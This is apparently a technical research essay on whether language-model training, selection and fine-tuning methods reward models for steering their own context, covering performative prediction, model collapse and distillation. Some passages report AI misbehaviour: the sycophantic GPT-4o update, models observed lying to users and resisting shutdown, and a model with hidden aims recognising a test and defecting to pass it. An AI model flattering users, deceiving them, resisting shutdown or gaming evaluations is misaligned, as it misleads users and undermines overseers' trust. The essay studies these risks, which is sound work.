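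Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy and found that selection produced more shift than plain training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it produced less. They take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. If so, an experiment on weak models could miss an effect that appears in better ones. However, the simulation is crude, and the pattern held only when users started evenly spread across the types and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

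Context swapping barely changed the shift here, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The 20 audiences become less alike over time, so a recommender that suits one may do badly with another. Language models would have the same difficulty if developers tried to swap them between users with long conversation histories.

### Choosing among language models

Developers routinely save several versions of a language model and choose between them. If they choose by loss on a fixed set of human-written text, steering gives a model no advantage, for the same reason it gives none in pretraining. Other scores can favor steering, as the two-token language shows. The table compares three finished models that differ only in $q$, the probability they give to the token with the easy continuation. That token's true probability is 0.5, and lower scores are better.

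| $q$ | Loss on fixed text | Loss on real answers in contexts the model chose | Surprise at own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.733 | 1.733 | 1.733 |
| 0.7 | 1.820 | 1.404 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 | 2.244 | 1.412 | 0.533 |

A developer who used the fixed text would keep the accurate model. One who let each model's outputs determine the context but graded the model on real answers would keep the model at 0.7, and one who measured each model's surprise at its own text would keep the one at 0.9. If random differences in training gave the models different values of $q$, the developer can select among them by score without any model learning from the scores. Selection compares complete results, so it includes the effect of a model's outputs on its context even if the training gradient did not.

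Developers are more likely to judge long generations by their quality than by how predictable they are. A model that steers every story towards the kind of scene it writes well might therefore win a comparison with other models. This is not always bad, since a reader may also prefer that story.

In a conversation, the user's next message becomes part of the model's context, so a model can influence its later inputs by influencing the user. If the selection score counts how satisfied users are or how often they come back, a model can raise its score by answering better or by changing what users want from it.

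Cases of this kind of selection are well documented. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

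Part of such a gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069. Choosing the higher-scoring copy would not favour any behaviour. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private variants, so their work shows that Meta had the opportunity to select on votes, but it doesn't show which behaviour the votes favoured. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

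The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a closer match. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving the remaining versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups responded. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

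The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, an update to the model, was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update anyway because of positive signals from users. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it and later called the launch a mistake.

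This case doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the update was also trained with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably added to the flattery. Such rewards are discussed later, with other fine-tuning methods. The reports also don't show that the model chose its words because of how users would react. But they do show that OpenAI chose between models partly by what users did after reading the output, and that it picked a model its testers thought tried too hard to prolong conversations.

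The pressure to select on user response continued after the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Users can also affect which models stay in service. According to Fortune (2026), devoted users once saved GPT-4o from removal. OpenAI later decided to retire it on February 13, 2026, despite another user revolt. At the time, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day.

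Selection on this scale is much weaker than in the unit tests, which used populations of up to 1,000 and repeated the copying throughout training. A single choice among 27 candidates can carry at most 4.8 bits of information about what the developer or the voters want, and it can only favour behaviour that at least one candidate already has. A developer who builds each new version from the previous winner repeats the selection, but over months and with few candidates. Selection alone therefore seems unlikely to produce strong steering at present, though it could reinforce a tendency that came from another stage of training.

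### Testing a pretrained model

Krueger's 2023 post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, suggests using the prisoner's dilemma test to look for failures of consequence-blindness in pretrained language models. Krueger acknowledges one difficulty, which is that the test was designed to compare learning algorithms, which receive the reward directly, whereas a language model that has finished training must be told its goal.

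Researchers could describe the game in a prompt, but the model's answer might depend heavily on the wording. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model on the game, using reinforcement learning that counts only the current reward. If the model still cooperated, he would regard this as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign" and advise against deploying it.

That conclusion seems too strong without further controls. If a model begins with a 99.9% probability of cooperating, it almost never tries defecting, so it has little chance to learn that defecting earns a higher reward. For a simple policy like the one in the unit test, the average push towards defecting is about 250 times weaker than it would be at 50%. The model could keep cooperating for a long time just because it learns slowly. A useful control would be a version of the game in which the previous action doesn't affect the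 reward. If the model cooperates just as much there, it isn't cooperating because of the later benefit.

A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that a pretrained model imitates people, and people plan ahead. The training data contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including advice to cooperate when the game repeats. A model that cooperates may only be predicting what a sensible player would do, and the commenter saw no reliable way to distinguish this from the model having an aim of its own. The same behaviour across a surprisingly wide range of prompts might suggest such an aim, since imitation should vary with the character the prompt suggests.

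Krueger had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that a model might fail because it imitates agents in its training data, and that he would worry most about failures that imitation doesn't explain. Someone replying to the commenter suggested testing models in situations so unlike the training data that simple imitation wouldn't help, perhaps in an invented language. Krueger also mentioned that the paper describing the test is probably in the training data. A capable model with something to hide could therefore recognise the game and defect in order to pass. Unfamiliar situations would help with this problem too.

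## What changes when the training corpus contains model-written text

Pretraining doesn't reward steering because a model can't change its own training text. But the web now contains model-written text, so the next model's corpus partly depends on what earlier models wrote. No training step rewards a model for this influence. Repeated retraining can still move successive models towards easily predicted text, mainly when people choose which outputs to keep.

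### From one model's output to the next model's corpus

A model generates text, people publish some of it, and web crawlers collect it together with human writing. A developer then trains the next model on the mixture. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of the $k$-th model and $D(\theta_k)$ for the corpus that exists after its release, the next model has the weights

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\theta_k)}\left[-\ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

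The corpus depends on $\theta_k$, the weights of a finished model, so the gradient still gives no credit for making later text easier.

Image datasets already contain this kind of loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the web-crawled dataset LAION-5B includes generated images. The JourneyDB dataset consists of pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney chose to enlarge.

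According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the argument for consequence-blindness partly breaks down once models train on model-written text, because the data are no longer independent of the model's behaviour. As far as the gradient is concerned, neither the earlier nor the later model is predicting itself, since they are different systems. But successive models can be very similar, and a model that noticed this might treat its own output as a guide to what the corpus contains.

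### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues define two ways in which a model can be the best one in such a setting. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that exist after its own release:

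$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate is tested on the data that it would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Only the second definition has $\theta$ under the expectation sign, where it also appeared in the objective that rewarded steering.

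Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who starts at 60% and refits to the results moves to 62%, then 62.4%, and settles at 62.5%, where the forecast matches the chance of heads. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This forecast is less accurate but makes the coin more lopsided, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

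The same thing happens in the two-token language, where the text after 0 is easy and the text after 1 is hard. Suppose the latest model writes half of each new corpus and people write the other half. If the model gives 0 a probability of $q$, then the share of texts that start with 0 is $0.25 + 0.5q$, and the next model learns that share. Starting from $q = 0.9$, successive models move to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, approaching the stable point at 0.5. The optimal point is about 0.90, where a model has a loss of 1.39 nats on the corpus it helps to create, compared with 1.73 at the stable point.

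Plain retraining fits each model to the existing corpus, so it moves toward the stable point rather than the optimal one. Finding the optimal point would require testing each model on the corpus that follows its release. A developer could do this by running several series of models side by side and keeping the series with the lowest training loss, but this would reveal an incentive that ordinary retraining leaves hidden.

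Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data depend only weakly on the model. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if drivers avoid roads that a forecast calls busy, the chance of a traffic jam might be one minus the forecast. A forecaster who starts at 30% would then refit to 70%, return to 30%, and keep alternating.

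Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are also close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that the two can be far apart in general. Language models don't meet these conditions, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, and also looks for stable points. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be more than one stable point.

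### When several predictions would come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with a bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ that the bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability then becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p - 0.1\right)\left(p - 0.6\right)\left(p - 0.9\right)$$

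A forecast is self-confirming, or a fixed point, if $f(p) = p$. Here the self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining never settles at 60% unless it starts there, because a small change in the forecast from 60% changes the probability of a run by more. For example, if the newspaper publishes 61%, the probability of a run becomes slightly more than 61%. The self-confirming forecasts that retraining can reach are therefore 10% and 90%.

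| Rounds of retraining | Forecast, starting from 50% | Forecast, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 32% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% |

The starting point alone determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Both final forecasts are perfectly accurate, so nobody could tell from their accuracy that the other outcome had been possible.

Under log loss, a forecaster who took its influence into account would instead forecast about 97% in this example, wherever it started. That forecast causes a run with a probability of 94% and has an expected loss of 0.25 nats, compared with 0.33 at either 10% or 90%. The forecaster would make a run likely because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict, and it would also overstate the risk, forecasting 97% when the probability is 94%. Retraining from a low starting point would have spared the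 bank, but only because the forecast happened to start low.

Real predictions can have several fixed points too. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an analysis of opinion polls which finds that a pollster could always publish at least one forecast that would come true without changing who wins. There may also be forecasts that would come true but change the winner. Publishing a forecast can also make it false. In the summer of 2014, one projection gave up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early the next year if nobody intervened. It turned out far too high, perhaps partly because it helped trigger the international response.

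Self-confirming predictions can also depend little on the initial facts. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then tears up the cheque and gives £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is the limit. In both cases, the accurate prediction is the same whatever the size of the original cheque.

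The post acknowledges that real donors are not this sensitive to predictions, and that forecasts mostly affect outcomes that were already close. According to the post, the effects are likely to be larger when a prediction suggests a new course of action. For example, an owner whose trusted AI forecasts zero profit might close the company, which would make the forecast true. The post also raises the concern that a predictor could learn such manipulation gradually, from small cases. A predictor that learns only by refitting to outcomes could drift into this, but refitting wouldn't favour the more manipulative of two equally accurate forecasts.

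A series of language models could drift as the perverse donor's recipient does. Suppose each model's output contains one percentage point more easy text than its corpus did, perhaps because of a sampling setting. In the two-token language, the share of easy text settles at 51% if human writing makes up half of every corpus, and at 59% if human writing makes up a tenth. With no human writing, the share rises by one percentage point per round until no hard text is left.

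In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in his online series *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski (2019) explored these problems through a forecasting system that is supposed only to be accurate. Its forecasts influence stock prices and votes, and the characters also worry that it will push the world towards whatever is most predictable, however grim. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* compares this with how states imposed permanent surnames, which made people easier to count, tax and conscript.

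Retraining is enough to produce self-fulfilling forecasts, but a consistent push towards predictable outcomes needs something that compares outcomes by how predictable they are. In the story, this is a part of the system that turns out, near the end, to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps this part because its useful information outweighs the errors caused by its manipulation. Gradient descent on a fixed corpus would penalise those errors and keep the information, as long as it could change one without the other.

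### Scoring rules when predictions affect outcomes

A better loss function might remove the incentive to influence outcomes. The usual guarantee that honest reports score best under log loss assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy, an early writer on scoring rules, stated this assumption in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) shows that without it, strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with two outcomes and audits.

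Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best expected score. And if the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

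The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. With two outcomes and a quadratic score, if the true probability moves one percentage point for every five the forecast moves, a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting by up to 10 percentage points. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses to the forecast, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

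With only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make this error as small as desired, but only by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' construction, if the outcome's probability moves half as far as the forecast, keeping the error below 0.01 makes accuracy near 2/3 about 360 times as important as accuracy near 1/2. A model trained on such a score would probably be poor at the probabilities where accuracy hardly affects the score.

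No proper scoring rule can make a predictor honest when there are three or more possible outcomes and training rewards the predictor for how its predictions affect them. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so a better loss function won't make it honest if its training rewards these effects.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several procedures reach a fixed point or come close to one by holding the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, then letting the outcome respond, and repeating. Repeated gradient descent is one of them. Which fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on a preference for outcomes that are easy to predict. Teacher forcing on successive corpora has the same structure. It keeps a model from choosing the bank run to improve its score, but it doesn't protect against a bank run if the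 first corpus already leans toward one.

### Filtering

So far we have assumed that each model's entire output goes into the next corpus. In practice, people publish the outputs they like, and developers discard text that looks poor. This adds selection among texts rather than among models.

Suppose half of a model's texts are easy and half are hard. People keep easy texts 1.5 times as often as hard ones, and the next model trains only on what they kept. The ratio of easy to hard texts is 1.5 to 1 after one round and is multiplied by 1.5 in every later round. After five rounds it is 7.6 to 1, so 88% of the texts are easy.

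Ferbach and colleagues analyse a general version of this process. A user sees $K$ samples and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward, a number for how much people like text or image $x$. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

$$p_{k+1}(x) = p_k(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_k}\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}$$

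In the 1.5-to-1 example, the two kinds of text differ in reward by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. With fewer samples to choose from, users have less influence and the change is slower.

| Round | Easy share, choosing from 2 | Easy share, choosing from 4 | Easy share, choosing from very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 77% |
| 4 | 69% | 77% | 84% |
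| 5 | 74% | 82% | 88% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if this continues without any other data, the model ends up producing only the samples with the highest reward. The average reward rises fastest while rewards still vary widely among the samples, and the variation eventually disappears. They also show that, when $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of curation have the same result as a standard form of preference training that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The strength of the penalty is $1/t$, so each round weakens it. Nobody has to intend this result, since the users only pick what they like and the developer only minimises log loss.

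In the two-token language, five rounds with very many samples lower the training loss from 1.73 to 0.60 nats because the corpus has become easier to predict, but the loss on the original human text rises to 2.18 nats. A developer who watched only the training loss would think the model was steadily improving, which is a good reason to keep a test set from before the loop began.

The last model in this series isn't steering, since 88% of the texts in its corpus do begin with the easy token. The preference for easy text came from the people who filtered the corpus. If they had preferred surprising texts, the same loop would have made the corpus harder to predict. But a filter that favours easy text and a model that steers towards it could produce much the same output, so researchers would need to compare a model with its corpus before concluding that it steers.

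Human text limits the drift. In the 1.5-to-1 example, the easy share settles at 59% if unfiltered human text makes up half of every corpus, and at 87% if it makes up a tenth. Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that a fixed proportion of real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the real distribution. The reward still increases, so the real distribution isn't a stable point unless all samples are equally well liked.

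Later work is less reassuring. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who choose samples to push a model the wrong way. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary curation made a model produce more and more airplanes, the most preferred class. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model against hostile curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed. Preferences adapt to the model's output while the model adapts to them, so both can drift, and diversity can collapse. The paper tests its theory on image models and GPT-2 trained on news text, and proposes a way to choose reference data that keep the process near a desired equilibrium.

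### Model collapse

Even without filtering, training on model output can degrade later models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses "model collapse" to mean the gradual decline of models trained repeatedly on their own output, and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Shumailov and colleagues also described this risk in 2024.

When each model trains only on text from the previous one, rare content disappears first. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's texts mentions a certain fact, and each new corpus consists of 1,000 texts from the previous model. There is a 37% chance that none of the texts in the next corpus mentions the fact. If none does, a model that learns the frequencies in that corpus exactly would never mention it, and neither would its successors.

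Common text can also disappear, although more slowly. In the two-token language, the share of texts beginning with 0 varies a little from corpus to corpus by chance. If each model trains only on the last model's output, nothing corrects these changes, and the share eventually reaches 0% or 100%. From a start of 50%, both outcomes are equally likely. Collapse therefore makes a corpus less varied, and so eventually more predictable, but it doesn't favour contexts because they are easy to predict.

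*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse depends on discarding the old data. In the paper's mathematical model, the test error keeps growing each round if new synthetic data replace the earlier data, but soon levels off if they accumulate alongside the original data. The two-token language shows why. If every round adds 1,000 texts to a growing corpus, the tenth round's chance error affects only a small part of the total, and later errors affect even less. However many rounds follow, the share of texts beginning with 0 typically stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its starting value.

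That result applies to random errors, but consistent ones behave differently. If people again keep easy texts 1.5 times as often, and each round adds as much filtered text as the original corpus contained, the easy share is 64% after five rounds instead of 88%. The share keeps rising because the original human text becomes an ever smaller part of the corpus, though reaching 88% would take hundreds of rounds. Keeping the old data is enough to stop random drift, but stopping a consistent bias also requires a steady supply of new human text.

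*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave so much synthetic text in the corpus that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. The safe proportion of synthetic data is uncertain. An earlier proof of stability allowed at most a third, and Ferbach and colleagues extend the proof to any proportion, provided the best available model is close enough to the real data and nobody filters the output.

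### Text about AI systems

Unlike a description of the weather, a description of AI systems in a training corpus can affect what it describes. When someone asks a model to continue a conversation as an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would write, and that prediction becomes the assistant's reply. A corpus in which assistants deceive their users could therefore turn out to be accurate about the model trained on it, and so could a corpus in which they are honest.

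This resembles the bank example, with the corpus as the starting forecast. Retraining could also amplify that forecast, because misbehaviour is more newsworthy than routine help. Suppose that 5% of the text about assistants shows them deceiving people, that each new model copies the rate in its training text, and that people publish deceptive exchanges 1.5 times as often as honest ones. If no other text entered the corpus, the figure would reach 29% after five rounds. Real corpora contain a great deal of other text, and post-training is meant to override much of what a base model would say as an assistant, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

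Researchers have observed models lying to users and resisting shutdown, behaviours that science fiction and alignment research described long before. This is only weak evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the alignment researchers had argued that these behaviours help with almost any goal, and they might have been right even if no model had trained on their writing. To separate the two explanations, one could train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how they portray AI, and include a version with similar stories about people. If the stories about people had as much effect as the stories about AI, the models would be learning about deception in general rather than about themselves.

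*How LLMs are and are not myopic* considers two responses. Developers could exclude model-written text from their corpora, which would make the data independent of the model again, but the corpora would still contain what people have written about AI. Or they could add more model-written text, chosen to show models behaving well, so that a new model would predict the same behavior from itself. The second approach could fail if a model inferred that it differs from the models in its training data and so should act differently.

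If a model had goals for its successors, it could try to influence them through its writing, for instance by producing text that people are likely to publish. However, pretraining would not reward it for succeeding.

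## Which fine-tuning methods reward a model for shaping its own context

Some fine-tuning methods reward a model for steering its own context, while others, like pretraining, do not. The difference depends on whether the model wrote the text before each prediction and whether an earlier token can get credit for a later result.

Almost every method below changes the model's weights in a direction of the form

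$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at position $t$, and $w_t$ sets how strongly training pushes the probability of token $y_t$ up, or down if $w_t$ is negative. Under teacher forcing, $c_t$ is text the model didn't write, and every $w_t$ is 1. A method credits a token for later results if $w_t$ depends on anything that comes after $y_t$.

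| Method | Who wrote the context? | Credit for later results? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | Someone else | No | Predicting the demonstrator's next token |
| Scheduled sampling | Partly the model | No | Predicting the original text after an altered context |
| DAgger | Mostly the model | No | Doing what an expert would do next |
| On-policy distillation, immediate scores only | The model | No | Matching a teacher model's next token |
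| On-policy distillation, later scores included | The model | Yes | Reaching contexts where the model matches its teacher |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best samples | The model | Yes, through the filter | Openings that lead to responses that pass |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Usually a model, before training | Yes | Openings of preferred responses |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | The model | Yes | Tokens that make a right answer likelier |
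| Reinforcement during pretraining | The corpus, plus the model's own thoughts | Yes, for thoughts | Thoughts that make fixed text easier to predict |

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is still teacher forcing, with a loss weight of 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. It doesn't reward the model for influencing later text, whether a person or a larger model wrote the demonstrations.

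Fine-tuning on text that someone else wrote can still give a token credit for the text that follows it, if the token's weight depends on how the response turns out. Shen and colleagues want developers to give more weight to informative tokens, or even negative weight to harmful ones, instead of weighting all tokens equally. Weighting tokens by whether the whole solution was correct gives this kind of credit, but weighting them by how rare they are does not.

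Suppose half of the demonstrated solutions to a maths problem start with "Let", use algebra and are right 80% of the time. The other half start with "Try", use trial and error and are right 20% of the time. A model trained on all the solutions learns to give each opening a probability of 50%. If the developer first removes the wrong solutions, 80% of the rest start with "Let", so the model learns to give "Let" a probability of 80%.

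The model is now more likely to write "Let" because of what tends to follow it. Whether this counts as steering depends on which text we compare its predictions with, since an 80% probability for "Let" is accurate for the filtered demonstrations but poor for the full set.

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling trains a model on contexts that include some of its own predictions, including mistaken ones. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that makes a random choice for each token. With probability $\varepsilon$, the training program puts the true token into the context, and otherwise it puts in one that the model predicted. The value of $\varepsilon$ starts high and falls during training. The model always has to predict the next token of the original text, whatever the context contains.

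The method worked well at first. On a set of captioned photographs, it raised a score for overlap with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1, and Bengio and colleagues used it to win a captioning contest in 2015. But replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary also raised the score, to 90.9, so about half of the gain may have come simply from disturbing the context. Always using the model's own words cut the score to 49.7.

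Although the model writes part of its context, $w_t$ is still 1 everywhere. Bengio and colleagues did not pass later losses back through the sampled tokens, which they left for future work, so their method gives no credit for shaping later context.

Scheduled sampling can teach a model the wrong lesson because it doesn't trace later errors back to the earlier words that caused them. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) gives the example of a translation that should read "The cat purrs". The model writes "dog" instead of "cat" and then favours "barks", which fits "dog". Scheduled sampling makes "purrs" more likely after "dog", even though the mistake was writing "dog".

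Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proves that this is a flaw in the objective itself. Suppose half of a corpus reads "cat purrs" and the other half "dog barks". When the program replaces the first word with a sample from the model, the sample doesn't depend on which sentence the program took from the corpus. So after a sampled "dog", the word the model is trained to predict is "purrs" half the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the model minimizes its loss by giving "barks" a probability of only 75% after "dog", although "barks" always follows "dog" in the corpus.

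Statisticians call such a method inconsistent, because it fails to find the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the best solution is to ignore the earlier words and predict each word from its position. Huszár suspects that the captioning system did well because training stopped before the model reached this solution. A model that ignores its context has nothing to gain by changing it, so this flaw would make steering pointless.

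Goyal and colleagues modified scheduled sampling so that a later loss can adjust an earlier word choice. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and the modified version feeds the next step an average of these lists, dominated by the most likely word. The later loss can affect the earlier choice because this average changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. On German-to-English translation, their best version scored 20.6 on a standard measure of quality, compared with 19.7 for the corresponding form of ordinary scheduled sampling and 19.1 for teacher forcing.

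Training now rewards the model for making the rest of the original text easier to predict. Usually the best way to do that is to write "cat". But an average of many words can carry more information than a single word, so the model could in principle encode a message to itself in small differences in its probabilities, like the extra digits in Oesterheld's Fibonacci example.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, keeps the model-written context but corrects the target. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train a learner on recordings of an expert. They then repeat three steps: the learner acts on its own, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data so far. In the earlier example, an expert who saw "dog" would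 answer "barks", so the model would learn how to continue correctly after its own mistake. Ortega and colleagues propose the same kind of correction for self-delusion.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, some learner in the series satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

where $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations the learners reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the cost of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$, whereas teacher forcing allows it to grow with $T^2$. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., among other tasks.

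DAgger's stated goal is a policy with the lowest loss in the situations it brings about. Optimising directly for that goal would reward steering. For example, a driving policy that took one wrong turn onto a long, straight road would make one mistake and then face hundreds of easy decisions. DAgger's training steps don't reward the wrong turn, because each round treats the situations already reached as fixed data and the expert's answer penalises the turn itself.

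The last step of the algorithm is less safe. It tests each learner in the series on the situations that learner reaches, then keeps the one with the lowest loss. This selection could favour a learner that reaches easier situations, like the driver on the straight road. Ross and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for a learner picked from the series at random, so developers could skip this comparison without losing it.

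### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. This is similar to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method in post-training. Whether it rewards the student for steering its own context depends on how the developer computes the gradient.

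Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called generalised knowledge distillation in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. It trains the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position of a text, which may come from the student or from a fixed dataset. By design, the gradient leaves out the student's influence on which text it wrote, which makes training more stable and reduces the compute it needs. The student therefore learns to match the teacher in contexts it wrote itself, but isn't rewarded for writing contexts where matching the teacher is easy.

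Even so, the student learned more than it did from fixed texts. When it wrote all the text, its average improvement was 2.1 times that of ordinary distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, include the influence that generalised knowledge distillation leaves out. They score each token the student writes by

$$r_t = \ln \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

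and train the student to maximise the expected total over the response. They split the gradient into two parts. One improves the expected score of the current token, and the other multiplies $\nabla \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ by the sum of all the later scores, $r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$, which is credit for later context.

This credit rewards a weak student for avoiding contexts it handles badly. Suppose the teacher starts half of its responses with A and half with B. The student can match the teacher perfectly after A, but after B it cannot avoid falling short by an average of 1 nat. Its total shortfall is smallest when it starts with A 73% of the time. It then falls short by 0.11 nats on the first token, but its expected later shortfall drops from 0.50 to 0.27 nats. A student that could match the teacher after both openings would do best by starting with A 50% of the time, as the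 teacher does.

Gu and colleagues saw something like this when their students, especially the small ones, sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. A repetition loop is an easy context in this sense, because both models predict the next token with near certainty. The total score also favoured short responses, to the point where students wrote nothing. They reduced the repetition by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's when generating training text, and the bias towards short responses by dividing the later scores by the remaining length. They didn't test whether the loops disappeared when later scores stopped counting, so it is plausible but unproven that credit for later scores caused them.

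A single setting connects the two approaches. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later scores count:

$$w_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

Every later score counts in full at $\gamma = 1$, while *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives that only the current token's score remains at $\gamma = 0$. *On-Policy Distillation*, a widely used 2025 recipe from Thinking Machines Lab, sets $\gamma$ to 0. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in a footnote that a higher value would be "more mathematically correct" but reports that it didn't improve performance. The recipe therefore doesn't reward the student for how its tokens affect later context, even though the student writes all the text and the recipe runs on reinforcement learning code.

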